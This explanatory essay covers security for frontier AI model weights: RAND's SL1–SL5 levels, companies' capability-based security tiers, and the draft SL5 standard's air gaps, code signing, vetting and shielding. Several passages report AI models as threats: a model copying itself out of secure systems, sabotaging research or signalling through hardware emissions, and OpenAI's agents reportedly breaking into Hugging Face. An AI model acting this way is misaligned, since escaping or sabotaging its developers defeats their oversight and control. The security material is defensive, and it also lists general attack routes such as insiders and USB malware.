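# Securing the weights of the most capable AI models: the cost to innovation and the risk of theft

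## Model weights, security levels and the claimed trade-off

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts until the model answers well, and they hold what it has learned. A large language model is stored as billions of these numbers and a comparatively short description of how to combine them, so anyone who copies the file has the model. Companies that sell access to a model but keep its weights private therefore have to guard the file, but how strongly they should guard it is disputed. Defences that could withstand the intelligence services of the most capable states would also hinder the people who build and sell the models.

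### What a thief gets

Most of the vocabulary for that dispute comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). RAND concentrated on weights, rather than on training data or source code, partly because weights are the product of everything a developer spends on computing time, data and methods. Among 2023 models, GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), which relays reporting by the Financial Times, puts the investment behind the most powerful models in the billions. A rival can avoid the costs of developing an equal model through exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of the weights from the developer's systems.

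A thief who has the weights still needs a few things to use them, including two that RAND names. These are computing power for inference (running the finished model) and the architecture, a short description of how the weights fit together. The architecture is harder to protect than the weights because an engineer can memorize it, and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), or less than a dollar for a text the length of a novel.

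A stolen model is harder to exploit than one might expect from that price. Its weights, a file measured in terabytes, have to be loaded into the memory of a cluster of specialised chips before the model can run. A state that wanted to use the model in thousands of offices and laboratories would need many of these chips, and engineers who could keep an unfamiliar system running.

A stolen copy of a model's weights also becomes outdated, and to build its successor the thief needs algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines these as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. Unlike stolen weights, which can be used immediately, stolen insights are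 useful only to someone with the chips, data and staff to apply them, but they remain useful in each later generation of models. Some can be explained in a short conversation, so a laboratory could secure its weights perfectly and still lose its lead if someone disclosed its insights.

Some safeguards are on the developer's servers, such as filters, usage records and the power to close an account, and they don't apply to a copy of the weights run elsewhere. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that people had used Anthropic's model Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic could see the misuse because the model runs on a system it oversees, and it banned and reported the accounts. Other safeguards are trained into the weights, as a tendency to refuse certain requests, and further training can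 remove them. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a cross-industry task force on the highest level of protection, judged the loss of safeguards much more damaging than the loss of intellectual property.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose, have the same weakness. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless". A stolen private model is in the same position once the thief can load it, and its owner cannot recall it. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024.

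### Who might take the weights, and how

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in national security, and compiled a list of 38 attack vectors. Each is a single technique that brings an attacker closer to the weights, and a real operation would combine several. The researchers included a technique if they found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts said it had been used in cases that never became public.

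RAND's list of attacks runs from exploiting unpatched software and guessing passwords through bribery, blackmail and tampering with suppliers to armed break-in and military takeover. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. RAND covers such a wide range to make the point that a strong defence against one kind of attack does not protect against the others. Excellent encryption, for example, does not help if a researcher has left a forgotten copy of the weights on another machine.

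Experts generally agreed that much of the danger comes from insiders who abuse their legitimate access out of grievance, for money, under blackmail, or because a foreign intelligence service placed them in the job. Thiergart would also count AI systems as insiders, which increasingly work inside the networks that hold the weights.

An air gap, which means that a protected system has no network connection to the outside world, removes many of the purely digital routes of attack. It can still be breached because people carry things across it. RAND cites the security firm ESET, which counted 17 families of malware that reached air-gapped networks on USB devices over 15 years, all suspected to be the work of states. One of RAND's experts estimated that there are about 300 unintended communications with the outside a year on classified networks that are supposed to have none.

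Distillation lets a rival copy some of a model's ability without stealing its weights. The rival sends the model large numbers of questions through its public interface and trains its own model on the answers. Securing the weights does not prevent this as long as customers can use the original model.

RAND then asked the experts how feasible each attack technique was for five classes of attacker, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class. RAND introduces each protective measure at the lowest level whose class of attacker could plausibly carry out the attack it counters.

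| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; a log of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
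| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | Use of the weights only through software that makes copying hard; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; encryption of weights while in use |
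| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters |

The budgets probably understate the top two classes. A state service has usually paid for its tools already and can reuse them, so each further operation costs much less than the tools did. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-type ones. RAND is also more tentative about protection at the higher level. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most of the attacks it faces, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

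### From SL3 to SL5

Up to SL3, a company mostly tightens security on its existing network. It keeps the copies of the weights in a few places, gives fewer people access, monitors them more closely and adds a second, independent layer of defence. Even this takes time. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most of the leading laboratories were between finishing SL2 and reaching a solid SL3. In December 2026, according to ProtoThema, two people familiar with the assessments told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or slightly below level three. Both accounts are informal.

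At SL4, the design has to assume that any ordinary program or general-purpose machine near the weights will fail, because an attacker of this class has a stock of zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Critical protections move into hardware, which may mean rebuilding parts of the data centre. One such protection is confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of itself. The number of independent layers of protection rises from two to four. Whatever remains exposed has to be small enough for people to inspect, often by hand, and RAND writes that shrinking it this far requires "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than the lower levels do.

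At SL5, with eight layers, the weights are kept on a network with no link to the outside except where the model is in production use. Software and hardware must come from inside the company or from an extremely reliable supplier. Security takes priority over keeping the service running, so if a critical fault stops production, engineers are not allowed to plug an outside device into the isolated network to find the cause.

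In 2024, RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible." Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, parts of the work could take years, and companies would probably need help from the national security community. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) holds that builders could now construct SL5 centres with proven technology, provided the centres only run finished models and their users accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. A laboratory that changes its code every day would find these conditions hard to meet, and RAND recommends such centres for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects. A draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* begins to set out requirements for model development.

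RAND leaves it to others to decide which models should have which security level, and companies have set their own criteria. Google DeepMind, for example, recommends its strongest protection for models that can automate AI research.

### The trade-off as an argument

The claim that high security slows AI development comes down to a few steps:

1. Protecting weights against the most capable states means fewer people, less code and fewer connections near them.
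2. Research and sales depend on all three.
3. So protection at that level costs speed, and probably revenue.

Against this stands a premise about the other side of the ledger:

4. A single theft can cancel a developer's lead or arm a dangerous actor, and nobody can undo it.

A person can accept all four steps, because theft can be a danger even if protecting against it is expensive. Whether the protection is worth the expense is a judgement that depends on how well supported each step is.

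Securing the weights requires fewer people, less code and fewer connections because skilled attackers look for any opening, and every employee with access, every program and every cable is a possible one. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". RAND's experts disagreed about how far a company must go. Some insisted that the number of people with access to the weights has to come down to the low tens; others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. A few held that SL3 measures would already stop everyone, and a few that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If either view is right, the money and time spent on SL5 achieve very little. The spending is justified only if SL5 would stop attacks that weaker measures would not.

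Research and sales do currently depend on people, code and connections. Researchers adjust and examine trained models, engineers keep rewriting the software that runs them, and customers reach them over the internet. Most of this work requires using the weights, but very little of it requires reading the whole file. RAND therefore thinks that narrow, copy-resistant interfaces could ease much of the conflict over staff access. Its experts disagreed about one such measure, a cap on how much data may leave the system in a given time. Some called it highly useful and nearly free of side effects, while others called it ineffective and seriously harmful to legitimate work.

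Few people on either side deny that strong security has drawbacks. Thiergart, whose task force exists to make SL5 available to American laboratories, said that the extreme compartmentalisation of information typical of government secrecy programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts on protecting algorithmic insights, the experts did not generally dispute either the need for strong security or its expense. They disagreed over whether the benefit was worth the expense in a given organisation. This finding applies only partly to weights, because insights are a harder case: guarding them restricts what people may say and where they may travel.

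The premise about theft combines two dangers that call for different defences. Well-resourced terrorist groups belong to RAND's third class of attacker, so SL3, if a company achieves it, should keep them from stealing the weights directly. The argument for SL4 and SL5 therefore depends on the threat from states, which could use stolen weights themselves or be the source from which others get them. A state that wants to erase a rival's lead needs large numbers of chips and, before long, the insights behind the next model. It may be able to get those insights without stealing the weights.

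## Which model capabilities call for the highest security

AI companies base the security of a model's weights on what the model can do. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) lists five "Critical Capability Levels". Each is the smallest set of abilities with which a model could cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. For each level, Google recommends a minimum level of security and explains why.

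Google bases its security levels on RAND's scale but adopts only the goals, leaving the specific measures open. It also added a "level 2+", which is SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The extra protection may include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team, and a round-the-clock search for intruders. Until April 2026, Google recommended plain SL2 for the three kinds of misuse in the table below, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI.

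| What the model can do | Level | Google's reason for protecting it | Google's reason for going no higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm on a severe scale | 2+ | Defences against some of these weapons are hard to build | The people it helps most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
| Give enough help with high-impact cyber attacks to add severe harm | 2+ | Well-resourced states might want it | Automated defence and social adaptation make the costs to innovation "likely not warranted" |
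| Systematically change beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high | 2+ | Manipulation could do harm on a severe scale | The harm comes more slowly and society can defend itself, which counts against costly measures |
| Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 | A thief could move on to stronger models, with lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI | The speed-up comes from whole systems, which counts against levels with substantial innovation costs |
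| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far stronger capabilities, perhaps with no defence against them | None given |

Google cites harm to innovation in its reasons for four of the five thresholds. For cyber attack, manipulation and faster research, it gives that harm as a reason not to recommend more security than the level shown. For automated research, Google accepts the harm and recommends "exceptional security", provided the whole field adopts it. Google bases the level for the weapons threshold only on who is likely to attempt the theft.

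When Google introduced the framework, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) already warned in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that stronger security measures "may also slow down the rate of innovation" and leave fewer people with access to the models. This was a general caution, and Google did not recommend a security level for each threshold until the next version. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommended the highest levels for models that can speed up AI research, because their uncontrolled spread could leave society unable to adapt. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, then added the manipulation threshold. By version 3.1, Google was weighing the effect on innovation against security for each capability separately. Google does not estimate that effect in money or months, so an outsider can check the direction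 of the argument but not whether the balance is right.

### Weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation

Google argues that a model would give the most help with weapons to people with few resources, who are unlikely to get past level 2+ security. The argument's weakness is that it covers only theft by the people who would use the model. A criminal group or a state could also steal the weights and then sell them or lose control of them. This is probably not the most likely outcome of a theft, since a state has little reason to give such a model to strangers.

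Google concedes that states might want a model that helps with cyber attacks, and level 2+ is not designed to stop states. Google accepts the risk because defenders can also use AI to repair the flaws that an attacker would exploit. That is a good reason only if defenders can repair flaws as fast as attackers find them.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems in 2026. An organisation that controls its own software and has a leading model can evidently fix many of its security issues.

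Software that other people maintain is a harder case. When Anthropic's models find a flaw in such software, the company warns the maintainers privately and publishes later. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that from January 2027 the company will wait 30 days before publishing a serious flaw, down from 90. Anthropic says it is shortening the wait because another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw. But attackers can concentrate on the flaws that take longer to resolve. Anthropic still holds unpublished reports of serious flaws that have passed the 90-day deadline, and it expects to need longer for critical infrastructure and for flaws that engineers can fix only by changing an internet protocol.

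Google's own caution is also evidence. In September 2026 it first released its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to vetted cybersecurity experts, to keep hackers from misusing it, according to The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Early testers used Argon to find a flaw in hospital software that other advanced models had missed. Controlling who has the model gives defenders time for the adaptation that Google relies on, and a theft during those weeks would end that head start.

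However, the thief's advantage is temporary. According to Mathur, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, estimates that the leading American companies are often a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. A Chinese agency that stole a cyber-capable model would therefore have it perhaps a year before its own country's laboratories could build an equivalent. That lead may be tolerable for a company that repairs its software in weeks, but not for a hospital that takes a year. Google's reason for level 2+ therefore still holds for models whose abilities are already widespread, but it looks weak for a new model in the months when only chosen defenders have it.

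There is much less evidence about manipulation. Google calls its manipulation threshold exploratory, and it stops at 2+ because it thinks the harm would build up slowly enough for society to respond.

### Faster research and automated research

Google recommends level 3 for a model that speeds up AI research because it expects the speedup to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows". A thief who copies the weights does not get the surrounding software or the researchers who know what to ask the model.

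Evidence from Anthropic partly supports this. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Human researchers were still in control, and much of the speed-up came from their use of models as research assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. If so, much of what a rival would want is know-how that isn't in the weights.

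The same study contains a point against Google, however. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported half that gain. The polls were informal, and the tools around the models may have improved between them. But the company and its working methods can't have changed as much in those months as the reported gain did, so the newer weights probably account for a large part of the increase.

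The risk also depends on who steals the weights. A criminal group would struggle to speed up research with them. Another AI laboratory already has researchers, tools and chips, and could use the stolen model in place of its own. A state with an AI industry could pass the weights to such a laboratory, and level 3 is not designed to stop a leading state's intelligence service. Google's argument is therefore strongest for thieves that level 3 would stop anyway.

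If the gain comes from whole systems, the case for level 4 is also weaker in one respect. A thief without a large supply of chips could do little with an automated researcher, because AI research requires running experiments. Google, in its own reason for level 4, mentions only actors with "adequate computational resources". But a model that could do the work of any research team could also write the missing software and devise the missing workflows, so the thief would need much less of the original laboratory. Computing power would remain scarce. The actors who have it are mostly large companies and states, and leading states are the attackers that SL4 addresses.

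The shift from models that speed up research to models that automate it will probably be gradual. Each task that models take over from people makes stolen weights more useful on their own, so the argument for stopping at level 3 weakens well before a model can replace a whole team.

Google's reasons could support a level above 4. Google writes that the theft of an automated researcher "could be catastrophic" if nobody can defend against the AI systems that follow. A model that could put a state years ahead would surely be a top-priority target, and SL5 is meant for such targets. Google describes its levels as minimums and gives no reason for stopping at 4.

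### What Anthropic and OpenAI attach to their top thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) also sets out the security that different capabilities call for, but as recommendations to the whole industry. Since a rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to follow them regardless of what its competitors do. The policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" at two capability thresholds.

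One capability that calls for the highest security is substituting for the world's few leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Google has no separate threshold for new weapons. For models that help people with basic training make known weapons, Anthropic asks mainly for precautions against opportunistic theft, which is close to Google's level 2+.

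The other threshold is for models that automate research. A company reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A company also reaches it if AI progress doubles in speed, automation plausibly caused much of the increase, and further acceleration is likely.

Anthropic defines the doubling as two years' progress in one. Suppose in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing power as the year before, and its methods become three times as efficient. Its effective computing power then grows 9-fold in one year (3 × 3) and 81-fold in two (9 × 9), so a developer at double speed would need 81-fold growth in a single year. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this, because research also depends on things AI may not increase, such as the number of chips available for experiments.

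The two companies therefore disagree about an important case, in which AI doubles the pace of progress while people still direct the research. Google's table would require level 3, and Anthropic's roughly SL4. Anthropic doesn't treat the weights as less important just because the gain comes from a larger system. It also leaves the level adjustable, since the security has to fit the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime.

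Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reached the "High" threshold needed security controls that met OpenAI's own High standard. OpenAI had not yet written a standard for the "Critical" threshold, and promised to halt further development of any model that reached it until it had. For AI research, Critical meant either full automation or a speed-up, sustained for several months, that produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI's top tier therefore starts at a much larger speed-up than Anthropic's.

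OpenAI also has a Critical threshold for cyber attack. Anthropic's table has no row for this capability, and Google's stops at 2+. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its framework after its model GPT-6 Astra came close to that threshold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI announced in September that Astra had crossed it. By November, the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes training clusters with no live internet access. OpenAI isolated them mainly to stop models from getting out by themselves, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, but the isolation also makes the clusters harder to steal from.

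### How near the top tier is

In a stock market filing on 10 November 2026, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic declared that it meets its own threshold for AI research. It based the decision on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, and called this assessment uncertain. The statements are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

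Anthropic had been less definite in the summer. In its public risk report of August, it put the speed-up from AI at less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just under double, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure was more than double. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

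METR found in its larger study that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and that its overall range for the speed-up is wider, from 1.3 to 3. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, judged from the study that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" line, thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

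These figures need some care because benchmarks measure well-specified tasks, at which AI may improve faster than it does at research judgement. The estimate also depends on internal models that the public cannot test. thezvi concedes that, from the released models alone, one could argue that Mythos brought a single jump and that the pace otherwise hasn't changed. Because of the redactions, outsiders also have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026). He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to say exactly how much.

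Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found by contrast "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google. Some components of the research were becoming automated, with people still involved. On that finding, Google's research would not reach even its level 3 threshold. Anthropic may be ahead, or the companies may be measuring different things, since a laboratory can automate much of its coding without shortening the whole process of turning an idea into a finished model. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

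None of the three claims to have the fully automated researcher for which Google recommends level 4. Amodei wrote on 30 November that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention but might be "capable of it in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. How close models are to the top tier depends on the definition. Under Google's, they have not reached it, but under Anthropic's, a company should already have security near SL4. In December, the Financial Times reported informal assessments that put Anthropic at or slightly below level three.

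The definitions also differ in how much warning they give. Anthropic's threshold can apply before the models that justify it exist, which leaves some time to build the security they need. Google's level 3 threshold applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", so it is met only after that acceleration has happened. To make up for this, Google sets an alert before each threshold, but it describes those alerts as only marginally earlier.

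## What the highest security level requires, and what each requirement costs

Google and Anthropic take their security goals from RAND but do not specify the measures for meeting them, so a company whose model reaches the highest capability tier still has to work out what to build. The natural starting point is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which the SL5 Task Force, the cross-industry group that Thiergart co-leads, published in March 2026. Her biography at MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, calls it the first standard for SL5. The contributors include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, who do not necessarily endorse all of it.

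The document is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, that the Task Force expects to revise significantly. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. A company would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards, which the draft does not repeat. The draft describes SL5, one level above what Google and Anthropic recommend, so a company aiming for SL4 could leave out some of the measures.

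### Why existing standards fall short

Operators of ordinary data centres can choose among several established security standards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares the most widely used ones with the needs of a single-owner data centre that trains frontier models. Its main finding is that none of them was designed for that kind of data centre.

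Existing standards are mostly written for attacks that cross the boundary between the data centre and the outside world, so they place the defences there. But most traffic in a training cluster runs between the chips, in enormous volumes, over networks that have no points at which to inspect it. Training also produces checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model's weights that let engineers resume after a crash. These copies are portable, and the standards do too little to control access to them.

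Another gap is the management plane, the controllers and programs that start the machines and update their built-in software. An intruder who takes it over can spread to every part of the cluster. Few companies make the specialised hardware, so buyers have little power to demand better security. Monitoring tools that work in an office may not keep up with a cluster's traffic, and stopping a training run to investigate an alarm wastes expensive computing time. Standards for unclassified work rarely cover emanations, the stray radio and electrical signals from which a spy can reconstruct data.

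The Foundation for American Innovation still considers the old standards a sound base, and recommends adding an overlay, a list of changes for AI. The SL5 draft is an overlay of this kind, built on the general catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST has also started its own work on AI data centres. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft from July 2026, covers the computing environment and leaves the site, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to a related project.

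Many of the SL5 draft's most burdensome rules concern those areas, so a company that builds now has no complete official standard to follow and may have to rebuild once there is one. For now, the draft has the company's own security chief certify its buildings. The Task Force says it is an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

### What the draft protects

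The draft calls the models that need SL5 "covered models", and each company decides which of its models qualify. The protection extends to research and software that would help a rival build something similar. It also extends to the data that goes into the models, which an attacker could poison, and to the models' answers, which an attacker could use to train another model (distillation).

The list is longer than theft alone would justify because the Task Force is also worried about sabotage. Thiergart argued in 2025 that sabotage is why security would still matter if China caught up. Two rivals in a close race have more reason to damage each other's work. She thinks that once AI systems do most AI research, a laboratory that lost weeks or even days to sabotage might never recover its position. Nobody can test that claim yet, but the concern about sabotage explains several rules that would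 do little to stop a person copying a file.

The models are also a threat, since one might try to copy itself out of the secure system or sabotage the research it is working on. Many of the measures that stop a foreign state would also hinder a model, and version 0.1 contains none aimed only at this threat.

### The network

The draft places development, training and internal use of covered models on the SL5 Network, which is air-gapped from the rest of the world. Inside it, smaller isolated networks called weight enclaves hold every system that reads the weights directly. Training, fine-tuning and running the model happen in these enclaves, as does interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal computations produce its answers.

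The air gap stops an attacker from breaking in over the internet and sending the weights back the same way. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the research institute IAPS, draws on 21 experts and lists three ways stolen weights could leave: the main network, the management network and covert channels. It also notes that the weights are hard to smuggle out unnoticed because they are so large. The enclaves take advantage of this by using hardware at the boundary to cap the rate at which data can leave, so that even an undetected intruder would need too long to copy the file. The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the results that staff need to take out, and the draft calls for other controls where they are not.

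The air gap hinders nearly everyone who writes software. Engineers constantly look things up, install public packages and use online services, and they can do none of this directly on this network. For that, they would need a second machine in a separate area with no path to protected information. Unlike other organisations that work behind an air gap, an AI laboratory can use its own best model inside it to help with the code. This should make up for some of the lost access, though not for information newer than the model.

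The SL5 Network can extend over several sites, including an office in a city like San Francisco. Each link between sites passes through two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the traffic. Weight enclaves cannot have these links, and each has to fit in one physical facility. Any transfer too large for the outbound cap has to be carried from one building to another on encrypted physical media, such as drives.

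This is a serious problem for a company that trains one model at several sites. During training, groups of chips compute corrections to the weights, called gradients, and exchange them so that every group continues from the same version of the model. They can do this continually over a fast link, but with drives each site would have to train alone until the next delivery, and the copies would diverge. The Task Force concedes that training across sites "may prove infeasible" under this rule. Its one suggestion, which it calls speculative, is to exchange gradients once a day during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores.

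This rule would have little effect on a company whose largest training run fits in a single facility, but a company with its chips spread over several sites might have to build a larger site or train a smaller model. The rule exists because it is unclear whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a leading state, even with several encryption devices in a row. The Task Force has asked for evidence on this, so the restriction could be removed from a later version.

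### Code near the weights

The draft allows a program to run inside an enclave only if the company has tested it for attacks at the level of a leading state and given it a cryptographic signature. The AI chips check the signature before they execute anything. The rule is meant to stop an attacker who has reached the enclave, perhaps through a corrupted update or an employee's help, from running a program that copies the weights.

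Signing each piece of code is not enough, because a compromised machine could run permitted operations in a sequence that leaks information, even if no single operation would. The draft offers two ways to prevent this. The chip's built-in software can reject any sequence that the company has not approved, or engineers can merge many small operations into large blocks and verify that the blocks are safe on their own and in combination. Either way, researchers must get each new sequence or block approved before they can use it. The Task Force does not yet know whether these methods are practical for training or interpretability.

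The draft also bans interactive coding inside the enclaves. Researchers usually run a few lines of code, look at the result and decide what to try next. Engineers do much the same when a training run goes wrong. Under the draft, engineers would need diagnostic tools tested and signed in advance, so unforeseen faults would be hard to investigate.

These restrictions apply only near the weights. On the rest of the SL5 Network, staff and AI models can try out code that has not been through full human review. A covered model can design and run its own experiments there, but only on confined machines and with few privileges. A company can therefore test a new training method on small models with little delay, as long as it doesn't count those models as covered. The strict rules apply when it uses the method for its next large model, because that run's training code has to enter an enclave.

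### The people

The network and code rules do little against an employee who has a legitimate reason to be near the weights. The draft therefore assigns every position to one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary company access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's background questionnaire, and the company checks it against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. At the top two levels, the company also interviews the employee and people who know them. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

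The obligations grow with the level. People at SenL-3 have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at SenL-4 also have to notify the company of their travel. Those at SenL-5 have to accept intensive monitoring of their work on the protected systems and restrictions on what they do after they leave. Some good researchers will refuse these terms, particularly if a competitor offers them a job without them.

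Sensitive operations on covered models need approval from two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian. This stops a bribed or blackmailed employee from acting alone, and it partly makes up for the weakness of private background checks. Two people can still conspire, so NIST's catalogue suggests rotating the duty.

The rule on physical access may affect more people than the approvals do. Staff can use the SL5 Network only from inside a Red Zone, the draft's term for a hardened area, where two authorised people must be present at all times. Anyone below SenL-5, the highest clearance, needs a constant escort who holds it, and the company logs everything the escorted person does. So a researcher who never touches the weights, and only wants to test code elsewhere on the SL5 Network, needs either SenL-5 clearance or an escort. A company could clear most of its research staff to SenL-5,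 but then the highest clearance would no longer be limited to a small group of custodians.

Government vetting methods would suit this workforce badly. Thiergart said that an extremely high proportion of technical staff in American laboratories are not US citizens, that some may be irreplaceable in critical positions, and that the official clearance process is too slow for the industry. Her figures came from informal contact with the companies. The draft therefore doesn't restrict jobs to citizens. It leaves open how to screen foreigners to an equivalent standard, and whether the company may do the monitoring at all in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

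Private screening may also be too weak for SL5. The Task Force writes that companies may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists vetting adapted to AI work as a task for government and industry together. Its agenda is based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts. Without this help, a company could bear the full burden of the personnel rules and still fall short of SL5.

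### Buildings and chips

The draft's building requirements draw on the rules for rooms where US agencies handle secret intelligence. A Red Zone is a sealed enclosure with soundproofed walls and no windows except those that safety codes require. People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, which keeps a stranger from slipping in behind an employee. Sensors monitor every entry point, and guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes, or 15 if the protected material is locked away.

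Existing standards neglect emanations, which pass through ordinary walls and doors. A Red Zone therefore has shielding against radio signals and a conditioned power supply that prevents information from leaking through the mains. In the enclaves, the racks that process covered models have a second layer of shielding, which weakens signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. One reason for this layer is that an advanced model might learn to send messages by varying its own hardware's emissions. The Task Force hasn't decided whether every rack needs the full specification.

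All equipment in a Red Zone has to be wired, and the draft bans cameras, microphones and video conferencing. A team with members at two sites therefore can't hold a video call in the room where it works. To talk, its members have to leave their screens and go to an ordinary office, where they must be careful what they say about protected work. Remote offices do spare engineers from moving to wherever the data centre is, and Thiergart said that getting them all to move to the desert would be extremely hard. But each office has to meet the same building rules as the data centre.

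How much a company has to build depends on which threats it wants to guard against. The draft would apply fewer of the intelligence rules to a company concerned only with theft of the weights and the keys that encrypt them than to one that also wants to prevent sabotage, model escape and the loss of algorithmic insights.

The chips are harder for a company to change than its buildings. In an ordinary server, a general-purpose processor controls the AI chips and can read their memory, so whoever takes over that processor can read the weights. The draft requires AI chips that block this access. Each chip would receive encrypted data, decrypt it internally, and encrypt the results before they reached the server. Traffic between the chips would also be encrypted, and each chip would resist, or at least detect, attempts to open it and read the data inside.

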